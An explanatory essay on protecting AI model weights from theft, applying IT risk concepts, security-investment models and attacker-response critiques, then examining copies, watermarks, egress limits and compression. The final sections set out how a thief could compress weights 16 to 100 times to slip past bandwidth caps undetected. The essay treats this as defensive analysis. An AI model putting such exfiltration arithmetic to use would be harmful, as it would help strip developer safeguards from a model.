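# Securing AI model weights: which risk factors a developer can control and which are external

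## The terms of IT risk and the claim that only some factors can be controlled

A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are learned numbers, and the code that runs them. A developer starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them over weeks or months of computation, first until the model predicts text well and then until it carries out tasks well. The finished weights are stored as a set of files. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

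Training infrastructure is the chips, networks, storage, software and facilities that the developer uses to train the model and later serve it to users. The weights pass through much of it. Chips must hold them in memory for the model to answer a question, storage systems keep spare copies, and engineers load them for testing. Protecting the weights therefore means protecting much of the infrastructure.

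A weight file is worth stealing because it is very expensive to produce but easy to copy. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) has paid for chips, electricity, data and research staff, and a thief who copies the weights avoids most of that expense. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, but far less than it took to train it. A developer can refuse customers, log requests and block dangerous answers only while people reach the model through the developer's own servers. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without these controls and can train it further so that it stops refusing requests. Rival companies, criminal groups and intelligence services could all want such a file, for different reasons.

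The terms used to assess the risk of model weight theft come from enterprise IT security, and they often come with a claim about which factors an organisation can control. According to this claim, an organisation has a good deal of control over its assets and some over the impact of an attack, but none over threats and little over likelihood. Whether this is true for model weights depends partly on facts about AI developers and partly on what the terms mean.

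### Five terms and a stolen database

Suppose a furniture retailer keeps the names, addresses and order histories of 50,000 customers in a database, and a criminal group wants to copy the records and sell them.

The database is the asset, something of value that security is meant to protect. The *Risk IT Framework, 2nd Edition* (2020), from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, counts anything of value to the enterprise's mission or strategy as an asset if damage to it could hurt the business. Staff, business processes, buildings, hardware and information all qualify. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 manual that the US standards institute wrote for federal agencies, includes image and reputation among assets, so the retailer's good name is an asset too.

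The criminal group is the threat: a person, group, system or event that could harm the asset. NIST counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as threats alongside deliberate attack, so a clerk who emails the customer list to the wrong address is a threat, as is a flood in the server room. NIST assesses attackers by their capability, intent and targeting. A close variant replaces targeting with opportunity, which suits the theft of weights better because a group may have the skill and the wish to steal something but no way to get near it.

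A vulnerability is a weakness that a given threat could exploit. People often run the two together, and Burnap (2021), in *Risk Management & Governance Knowledge Area*, part of a British reference work on cybersecurity, separates them with a database. A software interface accepts malicious input that makes the database misbehave, for instance by deleting tables. That flaw is the vulnerability, and the hacker who supplies the input is the threat. Not all weaknesses are in code. If the retailer never cancels the passwords of people who have left, the weakness is in a procedure, and NIST also finds vulnerabilities in governance and in dependence on outside suppliers of energy, technology and telecommunications. The words "a given threat" matter, because a lock that stops a bored teenager may not stop a foreign intelligence service. (RAND, a US research organisation, grades attackers and defences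 on matching scales for this reason.)

Likelihood is the chance that a threat acts and succeeds within a given period. NIST requires the period to be stated, and it might be six months, a year or the time until some milestone. "The database will probably be stolen" is not an estimate of likelihood because it gives no period, so nobody could say when it had turned out wrong.

Impact covers the harm a successful threat causes and who bears it. The retailer pays lawyers, writes to its customers and loses some of them, while the customers deal with the fraud. NIST counts harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the breached organisation, and this breadth is important for model weights.

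### How the terms combine

The usual formula is short:

risk = likelihood × impact

Likelihood has two parts, the chance that somebody tries and the chance that an attempt works:

likelihood = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

In an invented example, the chance that a criminal group goes after the retailer's database this year is 40%, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success, so the likelihood of theft is 4% a year. If a theft would cost €500,000 on average, the risk is €20,000 a year. The retailer can use these figures to compare remedies. Fixing the web interface might halve the chance of success, and deleting the records of customers who have bought nothing for years might halve the harm. Either change would then reduce the risk to €10,000 a year. The likelihood also depends on the period. If it stays at 4% a year and each year is independent of the others, the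 chance of at least one theft over five years is about 18%.

Threat and vulnerability both affect risk through likelihood. Attackers' intent and opportunity mainly affect whether they attempt an attack, while their capability relative to the vulnerabilities they find determines whether it succeeds. The asset's value affects both impact and likelihood. It helps determine the harm, and ISACA observes that critical resources may attract more attackers, which raises the frequency of attacks. A firm that makes its asset more valuable therefore changes the impact, and probably the likelihood, even if its defences stay the same.

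Not every definition of risk multiplies likelihood by impact. ISACA calls risk a "combination" of the two, while NIST calls it a function of them and deliberately prescribes no algorithm for combining them. Multiplication can hide important differences. A 4% chance of losing €500,000 and a 0.0002% chance of causing €10 billion of damage both come to €20,000, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem, since the retailer could survive only the first. Nor could anyone estimate the smaller probability well enough for the product to mean much. Burnap points to research on the limits of merging likelihood and impact into a single matrix or heat map, the coloured grid found in many company risk reports.

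NIST's alternative is to report a separate risk value for each type of harm, without adding them up. The retailer would then list its own losses separately from its customers' losses. This is better when the party choosing the safeguards is not the one suffering the harm, because a single total doesn't show who bears the losses.

### Where the control split comes from

In *Cybersecurity: A Business Solution* (2017), a guide for business owners, Rob Arnold names four risk factors that an organisation can control to different degrees: assets, impact, threats and likelihood (p. 22). An organisation has inside knowledge of its assets and a fair amount of control over them. It has some control over impact, by which Arnold means loss of an asset or damage to it. Threats, meaning adversaries and their methods of attack, are outside its control. Likelihood is never fully under the organisation's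 control, but the organisation can influence it, and managing risk consists largely of doing so.

Arnold places only one of the four factors, threats, wholly outside the organisation's control, and describes only "some" control over impact. Short summaries tend to make the claim more absolute, listing assets and impact as controllable and threats and likelihood as uncontrollable. Showing that companies can lower the likelihood of a breach would therefore refute the summary but not Arnold's claim.

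Vulnerability is missing from the list, although Burnap puts it among the four concepts at the core of most risk assessments (and leaves assets out). Arnold's likelihood includes it implicitly, because likelihood covers both whether a threat materialises and whether it succeeds, and success depends on weaknesses in the defence. Likelihood therefore combines weaknesses the defender works on every day, such as unpatched software and forgotten passwords, with decisions the attacker makes. This makes it hard to say whether likelihood is controllable, and treating the two separately removes much of the difficulty. For example, the retailer can repair its web interface but cannot make the criminal group give up crime.

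Arnold wrote for the owners, directors and senior managers of small and medium businesses with few resources to spare. For them, treating threats as external is a sensible simplification. The criminals who might rob a furniture retailer also target many other firms and may not know this one by name. Nothing the retailer does will change how many criminals there are or how good their tools are. The same is not obviously true of a company that builds one of the world's most capable AI models.

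Arnold's wording also ties control to knowledge, since it describes assets as what the organisation both knows from within and controls. The two often go together, but a company can have one without the other. If it has forgotten that it owns a server, it still has full power over the server but can't make use of that power. It may also know exactly which group is attacking it and be unable to do anything about the group. Knowledge of threats depends partly on other people's decisions. In testimony to a US House committee in 2017, Arnold complained that federal agencies scatter their data on cyber threats and classify too much of it for small firms to use.

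### How other schemes treat control

Besides the frameworks already introduced, many companies use Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for quantifying risk. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) divides risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. Control plays a different role in each of these frameworks.

| Scheme | Main factors | Sorted by control? |
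|---|---|---|
| Arnold | Assets, impact, threats, likelihood | Yes, factor by factor |
| ISACA | Internal and external context, plus the organisation's capabilities | Yes, but for circumstances, not for threat, likelihood or impact |
| NIST | Threat, vulnerability, predisposing condition, likelihood, impact | No |
| FAIR Institute | Loss event frequency, loss magnitude | No |
| Burnap | Vulnerability, threat, likelihood, impact | No |

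ISACA's view is the closest to Arnold's. It defines risk factors as conditions that affect how often a bad event happens or how much harm it does, and it explicitly divides the contextual ones into internal and external by how much control the enterprise has over them. The enterprise largely controls the internal factors, though they are not always easy to change, while the external factors are largely outside its control. *Risk Analysis Then and Now*, Cooke's 2019 column for ISACA, lists nine internal factors, including strategy, company size, known IT problems and the decision whether to outsource, but only two external ones, the threat landscape and the demands of regulation.

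Cooke compares this with a 1984 article on audit risk, in which all five factors are internal. Cooke thinks the most likely explanation is that the internet barely existed at the time and IT was hardly regulated. That explanation is a guess about one article, but it is plausible, and it suggests that the number of external factors grew as companies connected their systems to outside ones.

The outsourcing entry shows that the internal and external columns overlap. Cooke lists outsourcing as internal because the company itself decides whether to rent computing from a cloud provider. Once it does, though, it relies on a provider over which it has only limited control, and the provider's competence affects how badly things can go.

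ISACA also uses "internal" and "external" in a second sense, for the actors behind threats. Staff and contractors are internal actors, while outsiders, competitors, regulators and the market are external ones. This conflicts somewhat with the idea that threats as such are beyond control, because the retailer hires its clerks, decides what each of them may open and can dismiss them. The two senses are still distinct. ISACA does not claim that an organisation controls a threat because the actor is internal, and a dishonest employee with the right passwords may be harder to stop than a stranger.

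NIST arranges its factors as a causal chain and has no need of the question. A threat source initiates an event, the event exploits a vulnerability, and harm follows. Control comes up only in the list of threat sources, where NIST distinguishes failures of equipment that the organisation controls from disasters and failures beyond its control. Even so, the chain has something to say about control through what NIST calls predisposing conditions, standing facts that raise or lower the chance that an event, once begun, does harm. Its examples include a building in a flood-prone region and a computer with no outside network connection. Both are things an organisation can often choose. A firm that unplugs a computer from the internet has done nothing to the hackers, who are as numerous and skilled as before, yet it has made an attack over the network much less likely to reach that machine. The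 threat can be external while the exposure to it is a matter of choice. (Attackers may then look for another way in, a response NIST calls threat shifting.)

FAIR takes the division furthest. How often losses occur depends on how often threats act against the asset and on susceptibility, the chance that an action results in a loss. How often threats act depends on how often an attacker comes into contact with the asset and on the probability that the attacker then acts. Susceptibility depends on the attacker's capability relative to the strength of the defence. For the retailer, these factors are how often criminals come across its website, how many of them think it worth attacking, how skilled they are, and how strong its defences are. FAIR also divides the size of the loss into primary and secondary losses.

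That tree doesn't show who controls each factor, but the safeguards that go with it strongly suggest an answer. The Open Group, a standards consortium, maintains its own version of the method. Its *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) keeps four kinds of safeguard: avoidance, deterrent, vulnerability and responsive. It groups them by whether they make losses rarer or smaller. Deterrence makes sense only if a defender can affect whether an attacker chooses to act, which is a fact about the threat as much as about the defence. It therefore doesn't fit a classification that treats all threats as uncontrollable.

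FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Framework for Effective Cyber Risk Management* (2025) acknowledges that the original FAIR model does not describe how safeguards affect the risk factors, so analysts long had to estimate for themselves how much a defence reduced susceptibility. A companion standard now addresses this gap. Arguments about control call for similar caution, because it is easier to show that a factor responds to the defender's actions than to show how much it responds, and evidence for the size of the effect is often thin.

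FAIR also traditionally counts only losses to the organisation doing the analysis. It lists six kinds: lost productivity, the cost of response, replacement, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage and damaged reputation. Harm to customers or strangers counts only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost sale. This limitation matters especially for AI, because an analyst could apply the method correctly to stolen model weights and still leave out most of what worries people about the theft.

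### Three grades of control

Three grades of control describe these cases better than "controllable" and "uncontrollable" do. A defender has direct control over a factor it sets itself, such as how many years of order history the retailer keeps. It has influence over a factor that its choices affect but don't fully determine, such as the chance of a theft this year. A factor is external if the defender's choices don't change it, as with the existence of a black market in stolen addresses.

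The way to tell them apart is to ask what would change if the defender chose differently while everyone else started from the same position. On this test, a measure that lowers the likelihood of theft from 4% to 3.9% counts as influence, and so does one that lowers it to 0.4%. Calling a factor "influenced" therefore doesn't show how much the defender can change it. The grades also leave out cost. The retailer could directly remove most of its exposure by shutting its online shop, but it would be out of business within the year.

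A grade of how controllable a risk factor is must specify whose control it measures, because the answer can differ between parties. Suppose the flaw in the retailer's web interface is in software bought from a supplier. The supplier can rewrite the code, while the retailer can only install the repair once it exists or take the site offline until then. The police can do nothing about the flaw but may be able to arrest the people using it. Model weights involve more parties, since the developer may run its model in another company's data centre, on chips from a third company, under the laws of one or more states.

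A claim that a factor can be controlled should state the period it covers, just as a likelihood should. The retailer has few options on the day it learns of the flaw. Given a year, it can replace the software, retrain its staff and move the most sensitive records elsewhere, so a factor that is external this week may be open to influence by next spring. Control can also be lost over time. Before the theft, the retailer decides who may see the records and how many copies exist. Afterwards, its own database is intact, but it has no control over the stolen copy.

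## What the control split assumes about attackers and defenders

Arnold offers the control split as practical advice and doesn't argue for it step by step. For it to hold, roughly five things have to be true:

1. The asset has a known place and a boundary.
2. The organisation can assess each risk factor separately from the others.
3. The defender's choices do not change the threat.
4. Outside forces mostly determine the likelihood.
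5. The organisation can limit the impact, because the impact falls on it.

All five are reasonable for a business like the furniture retailer. Its customer database sits on one server, with perhaps a backup or two, and the retailer knows who can log in. It makes sense to estimate the factors separately because different people know about them: an insurer has a rough idea how often criminals attack shops of this size, a security tester can find out how easily they would get in, and the accountant can work out what a breach would cost. The threat doesn't depend on the retailer, since the same criminals target many firms at once. Burnap gives ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as an example of indiscriminate disruption.

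In Security Boulevard's *Six Levers That Quietly Change Your Risk and How to Spot Them* (2025), Tony Martin-Vegue describes learning how much outside factors affect likelihood. As a risk analyst at a regional bank in 2011, he told the board each quarter that risk was falling because the bank was spending on security. Then a wave of attacks that flood websites with traffic made the bank's exposure feel higher, regardless of its spending. He now thinks most changes in risk come from outside a firm, but the article also warns that a firm can attract more determined attackers by moving into a field such as healthcare.

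The retailer also pays much of the cost of a breach, so it has both the means and a reason to limit the damage. Larger organisations often reason the same way. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) gives the example of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which estimated the consequences of a terrorist attack by looking at physical damage to its own facilities and left out wider social disruption. The council thought this might be good enough for the agency's managers but not for judging the real risk.

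Four of these premises depend on facts about particular assets, attackers and victims. The premise that an organisation can assess the factors separately depends partly on logic, and simple models are enough to show where it fails.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Much of the economics of security spending builds on the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). The model has three basic quantities: the probability *t* that someone attacks, the vulnerability *v* (the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security), and the loss *λ* from a successful attack.

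expected loss = t × v × λ

For the retailer, this is 0.4 × 0.1 × €500,000, or €20,000 a year, as before. The firm can now spend an extra amount *z* on security. This lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S(z, v)*, with diminishing returns, and no finite amount lowers it to zero. The net benefit is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost:

net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × t × λ − z

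The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Suppose threat times loss is $400,000, vulnerability (v) is 50%, and spending z dollars lowers the chance of a successful attack to S = v / (1 + z/100,000). With no spending, the expected loss is $200,000. Spending $100,000 would halve the chance of success to 25% and reduce the expected loss by $100,000, so the firm would gain nothing overall. The best amount is about $41,000, which lowers the chance of success to about 35% and the expected loss by about $59,000.

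In this example the firm should spend about 21% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of functions *S*, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and is often much less. For the retailer, the limit would be about €7,400 a year on top of its existing protection. In one of the families, the firm should spend nothing on extremely vulnerable information, because a modest amount would hardly make it safer.

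The 37% rule depends on how returns change as spending rises. According to *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023), two mathematicians independently extended the rule to all log-convex functions. Roughly, this means that each further euro reduces the breach probability by no larger a percentage than the one before. The rule can fail if returns rise at first and only later diminish, as they might when a half-finished defence gives almost no protection.

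Gordon and Loeb hold the threat probability fixed as a simplifying assumption, so a firm can spend money to reduce its vulnerability but not the threat. They expected firms to have more influence over vulnerability in general, which is close to Arnold's view, but they note in a footnote that if each employee with access to the data counts as a threat, the firm can reduce the threat by restricting access. They also left out catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. The theft of a frontier AI developer's weights might well be a loss of this kind, so the developer can't use the 37% rule to work out its security budget.

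Holding the threat fixed let researchers study vulnerability on its own, and newer versions of the Gordon-Loeb model often do something similar. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) model attacks that come in bursts, with each attack temporarily making another more likely. The firm can watch attacks arrive and spend more during a burst, but neither its spending nor the success or failure of earlier attacks affects when new ones arrive.

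### What happens when the attacker responds

Ebel and Mitra added an attacker who looks at the defences and then decides how hard to try. In one of their numerical examples, each attempt costs the attacker 1 and a breach is worth 10. The attacker makes whatever number of attempts has the highest expected profit.

If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, the attacker makes about two. If the defender cuts that chance to 24%, the attacker makes nearly four, since a breach is still worth the extra effort. The overall chance of a breach then falls from 93% to 63%, not to the roughly 40% that a defender would calculate by expecting two attempts.

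If the defender keeps spending, the chance of success per attempt eventually falls below about 10%, and the attacker stops because attacking is no longer profitable. The chance of a breach is then zero, but the fixed-threat calculation would still put it at about 17%. So treating the threat as fixed can make a defence look either better or worse than it is. Ebel and Mitra found that the defender should generally spend substantially more than the original model recommends.

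The attacker in this example cares only about expected profit and knows exactly how vulnerable the system is, which may not be true of an intelligence service. Still, the example shows that an estimate of vulnerability can change the correct estimate of threat.

Defence can also make an asset more attractive to attackers. Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, models two competing platforms whose users benefit from having many other users. Better security brings in users, and more users let hackers operate on a larger scale. The same spending can therefore both deter hackers and attract them. This is a theoretical result about incentives and doesn't estimate which effect is larger, but it links security, user numbers and hacker activity, which a risk register would list separately.

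### Cox's critique of the product formula

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies had to decide which bridges, ports, power stations and other infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Several of their methods used a product very like Gordon and Loeb's:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) argued that this formula could not reliably guide spending. Its terms are ambiguous and subjective, its scores don't add up properly across targets, and a ranking by score doesn't show how best to divide a budget. Cox also objected that the formula leaves out correlations between its factors. Terrorists adapt their plans to what they learn, so an analyst who assigns probabilities to their actions without modelling how they choose can get the risk wrong.

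Assessing threat and vulnerability separately can give the wrong answer when the two are correlated, even if the defender has done nothing to change the attacker's intentions. Suppose that on half of all days the chance of an attack is 80% and so is the chance that it succeeds, while on the other half both are 20%. Perhaps the attacker waits for days when few guards are on duty. Threat and vulnerability each average 50%, and multiplying these averages gives a 25% chance of a successful attack on a given day. The true figure is 34%, because the attacks come mostly when the defences are weak.

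Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give a subtler example with invented historical data. Attackers have used two methods, A and B, with these results:

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

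The defender can't tell elite attackers from ordinary ones and sees only the bottom row. Method A looks about four times as dangerous as B, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. But B works better for both groups of attackers, and A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers happened to prefer it. If the stronger defences push attackers from A to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

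The defender's measurement of its own weakness depended partly on who had been attacking, which the defender overlooked. Companies can easily make the same mistake with real security logs. A company whose systems have withstood thousands of attempts by amateurs has learned very little about how they would fare against a foreign intelligence service.

Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008) had already raised the same general objection about corporate IT in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*. They observed that managers treat security like any other investment, although hackers change their strategies in response to what a firm does. Like Cox, they recommend predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing a defence on that basis.

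### An attacker with two targets

In a simplified, invented example, one attacker is certain to attack either target A or target B. A successful attack would do the defender 100 units of damage at A or 80 at B, and either attack would succeed with probability 0.5. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible and can see how well each target is protected. The defender then improves A's protection, which cuts the chance of success there to 0.3.

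| | Expected loss if A is the target | Expected loss if B is the target | Attacker chooses | Actual expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | A | 50 |
| After | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | B | 40 |

An analyst who treats the threat as fixed would report that the expected loss had fallen from 50 to 30. It has fallen only to 40, because the attacker has moved to B. The improvement is still worth making, but it reduces the expected loss by only half as much as the analyst would report.

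The defender also wasted part of what it spent at A, because cutting the chance of success there to 0.4 would have been enough to bring the expected loss down to 40, the same as at B. To bring the actual expected loss down to 30, the defender would also have to cut the chance of success at B to 0.375.

The result is worse if both targets hold the same weights. Suppose systems A and B each store a complete copy of a model's weights, so that theft from either causes a loss of 100. Improving A alone then achieves nothing, because the attacker moves to B and the expected loss stays at 50.

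Strengthening A reduces the expected loss more under other assumptions. If the attacker can't see that the defender has strengthened A, it will keep attacking A and the expected loss will fall to 30, as the fixed-threat analyst predicted. The same happens if the attacker values B much less than the defender does. If it valued B at only 50, for example, it would expect to gain 25 from B and 30 from A, so it would keep attacking A. If every attempt cost the attacker 45, attacking A would have been barely worthwhile before the improvement and neither target would be worth attacking afterwards, so the expected loss would fall to zero.

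In each of these cases, the analyst's mistake was keeping the old threat figures after changing the vulnerability. Multiplying the factors still works if the threat figures are updated. Once the attacker has moved to B, threat times vulnerability times consequence is 0 × 0.3 × 100 for A and 1 × 0.5 × 80 for B, which correctly adds up to 40.

### Replies from users of the formula

McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), who supported the product formula, recognised in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* that adversaries such as terrorists choose targets by weighing risk, reward and opportunity. Their method estimates the likelihood of a threat only after assessing consequences and vulnerabilities, and it allows for attackers who change their preferences in response to spending on security. An analyst can therefore keep the formula's three factors and still revise the threat estimate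 when the defences change.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities, including those of earthquakes and terrorist attacks, depend on what the analyst currently knows. An analyst can therefore use experts' estimates of how likely an attack is.

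Brown and Cox replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can respond to an analyst's report. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, a terrorist who learns of the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are unlikely to work. The third attack then becomes the most likely, so the terrorist's response to the ranking makes it wrong.

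Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can still do its own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. An analyst would expect the attacker to choose B and put the whole budget into defending against it, saving 540,000 lives on average. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Splitting the budget between the two then saves 576,000.

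The exchange continued in the journal's letters. Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

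Brown and Cox are right that if the formula can reverse the correct order of priorities, nobody should trust it to set them without checking how attackers would respond. Ezell's point about scale is harder to dismiss, because a model of the attacker's choices needs information about its goals, budget and knowledge, and the defender may have very little of that. Brown and Cox suggest getting around this by choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss across all the attacker behaviour that the evidence allows. In the two-target example, a defender with no idea which target the attacker prefers would plan for the larger of the two expected losses, 30 and 40, and so reach the correct figure of 40 without predicting the attacker's choice.

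The National Research Council took a position between the two sides, though closer to Cox's. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break down risk, but found their product inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism. Analysts could in principle estimate each factor conditionally on the others and still multiply them, but the product can't easily represent how a choice about one factor changes the rest.

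The council also found that most of the formula could stop mattering in practice. The US emergency management agency, FEMA, lacked the staff to assess every applicant for its security grants, so it set vulnerability to 1 for all of them. It usually gave threat a weight of only 20%. Population dominated the remaining term, consequence, so FEMA was roughly allocating money by population.

### Where the split remains useful

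An organisation can safely assess the factors separately if attackers don't notice its defences, can't switch to another target or don't have time to. Untargeted crime often meets this condition. Suppose the attacker in the two-target example picks A or B by tossing a coin. The expected loss falls from 45 to 35 when the defender improves A, exactly as an analyst who held the threat fixed would have predicted. Much ordinary cybercrime is closer to this random choice than to a careful one. Burnap describes "routine risks", such as car accidents, for which people have good statistics and agreed safety measures, and a retailer facing mass-produced scams can treat many of its risks similarly.

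The control split fits accidents and natural hazards even better. Engineers used the product formula to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century, and the National Research Council judged the US government's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. An AI developer can estimate the chance of a fire in a data centre, or of an engineer copying files to the wrong place, without allowing for an opponent who adapts to the defences. The factors can still become linked over long periods. Better flood defences encourage people to build on the flood plain, as the council notes, so the next flood to overtop them does more damage.

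Separate assessment is also safer over short planning periods. The council distinguishes short-term models, which can use current intelligence about an enemy's intentions as a fixed input, from long-term ones, which must cover many kinds of disruption. How short the period must be depends on how quickly the attacker can change its plans. A criminal with a list of a thousand vulnerable websites can move to the next one within minutes, while a spy agency that spent two years placing someone inside a company can't easily start again elsewhere. A developer deciding which flaw to repair tonight can usually take its attackers as given. If it is designing a data centre that will hold its weights for five years, it has to expect attackers to study the building and look for another way in.

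## The asset: control over something that can be copied

Sorting risk factors into those a developer can control and those that are external assumes that the asset has a known location and a boundary. This is nearly true of model weights on the day training finishes. They are a set of files, and the developer decides how many copies exist, where they go and who can open them.

A developer makes some decisions about copies of the weights before training ends. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete snapshots of the weights, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. The developer chooses how often to save checkpoints and when to delete them. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be almost as capable as the finished model, so it needs almost the same protection. Serving the model creates more copies, because every group of chips that runs the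 model has to hold a full set of weights, and a popular model needs many such groups.

The developer also chooses where the copies are kept. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* distinguishes five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, use inside the company, public service over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. A developer can avoid some of these, for instance by refusing to install its model on customers' machines. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that one simple rule from the earlier report, storing weights only on servers, never on laptops, eliminates whole categories of attack.

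A developer also chooses who can access the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that access to its weights required authorisation from two people. A developer can also choose whether to keep the weights with several cloud providers, with one provider or in its own buildings, and each choice gives it a different boundary to guard. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its published goals because it was building more of its own.

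The developer controls all of this directly, but only for the copies it knows about. Engineers make copies for experiments and forget to delete them, and RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes finding an extra, less secure copy.

### After a copy escapes

A thief can steal model weights by copying the file, which leaves the original in place. The developer's service keeps working, and there may be no obvious sign of the theft because servers read the weights all day in normal use. By contrast, someone whose laptop is stolen soon notices that it is gone, and can get it back if the police find it.

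A leaked password is similar, because its owner still has it and may not know that anyone else does. But a password is valuable only while some system accepts it, so the owner can make the thief's copy useless by changing the password. Stolen weights, however, run on any suitable chips without contacting the developer, so replacing the model on the developer's own servers doesn't affect the stolen copy.

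The closest comparison to stolen weights is a leaked trade secret, such as a recipe. The owner can still use the recipe, but so can a competitor who has learned it. A court can order a company within its reach to stop using the recipe and pay damages, but it can't make anyone forget it and has little power over a foreign intelligence service. Losing weights is worse in one way, because a recipe still needs a cook, while a weight file is ready to run on the right hardware. However, weights are harder to steal, because moving terabytes of data takes far longer than explaining a recipe.

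A developer can at least try to make a stolen copy traceable. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer made that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one data-centre chip, and it was still readable without error after further training. However, the test covered only one layer of one model and didn't include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. To find the watermark, the developer has to examine the suspect weights, which it can't do if the thief keeps them on private machines. A match could show which data centre the weights leaked from and support a lawsuit, but it wouldn't recover the stolen copy.

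A stolen copy loses commercial value over time. A rival who steals this year's best model may find better ones on sale next year, so a developer that improves its models quickly shortens the time a thief can profit from a stolen one. This helps much less against misuse, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after the developer has released a better one.

Much of this also applies to the furniture retailer, which can't recall stolen customer records either. The main difference for the boundary is the size of the file.

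### Size as a protection

The 2-terabyte file of a model with a trillion weights, or parameters, contains 16 trillion bits. The time it takes to send it over a network is

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes about 4.4 hours. The developer can slow it with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 18.5 days.

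The same cap would hardly protect the retailer. If each of its 50,000 customer records takes up 2 kilobytes, the whole database is 100 megabytes, and a thief can copy it out in 80 seconds. A thief can also sell half a customer database for about half the price, whereas Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. A developer that notices the transfer on day ten and cuts the connection may therefore have lost very little.

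In May 2025, Anthropic described its first egress limits as preliminary. It expected them eventually to be so low that a thief who had broken into much of the company's systems would still find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. The cap is useful even after an intruder gets in, because it gives the developer more time to notice.

But a developer can't set a very low cap on every system. A limit of 10 megabits per second lets out about 108 gigabytes a day, and a large AI service may have to send its customers much more than that. A service that sends a terabyte a day needs about 93 megabits per second on average. A thief who managed to use all of that capacity could copy out the 2-terabyte file in two days. Egress limits therefore work best on storage and training systems, which don't serve customers, and less well on the servers that handle customer requests.

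The amount of data a developer sends to users also depends on the product. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who receives ten pages of text a day accounts for 240,000 bits. Adding one image a day raises this about fiftyfold, and adding half an hour each of audio and video brings the total to more than 9 billion bits, nearly 40,000 times the figure for text. They suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send out images, audio and video, so that the developer can tightly cap the language model servers' output. Without this separation, a developer that adds video to its product loses some of the protection that the weights' size provides.

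### How far compression weakens the barrier

The calculation also assumes that the thief sends the file at full size. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, often to a half or a quarter of their original size. At a quarter, the 2-terabyte file becomes 500 gigabytes and takes 4.6 days to send under the 10-megabit cap.

Brown and colleagues argue that a thief can compress a model much further than is practical for everyday use. A model in everyday use has to run quickly in its compressed form. A thief only needs the compressed form for the transfer, and can repair some of the damage afterwards with extra training. They report compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss of ability, enough to cut the time for a theft from months to days.

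The table applies these figures to the 2-terabyte example, assuming for illustration that the developer has a 5% chance of noticing the transfer each day.

| Outgoing speed | Compression | Transfer time | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | None | 4.4 hours | 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | None | 18.5 days | 39% |
| 10 megabits per second | 16 times | 28 hours | 94% |
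| 10 megabits per second | 100 times | 4.4 hours | 99% |

The cap makes the transfer a hundred times slower, but compressing the weights a hundredfold cancels the slowdown. The developer could lower the cap further, but on a public service it must stay high enough to carry customer traffic.

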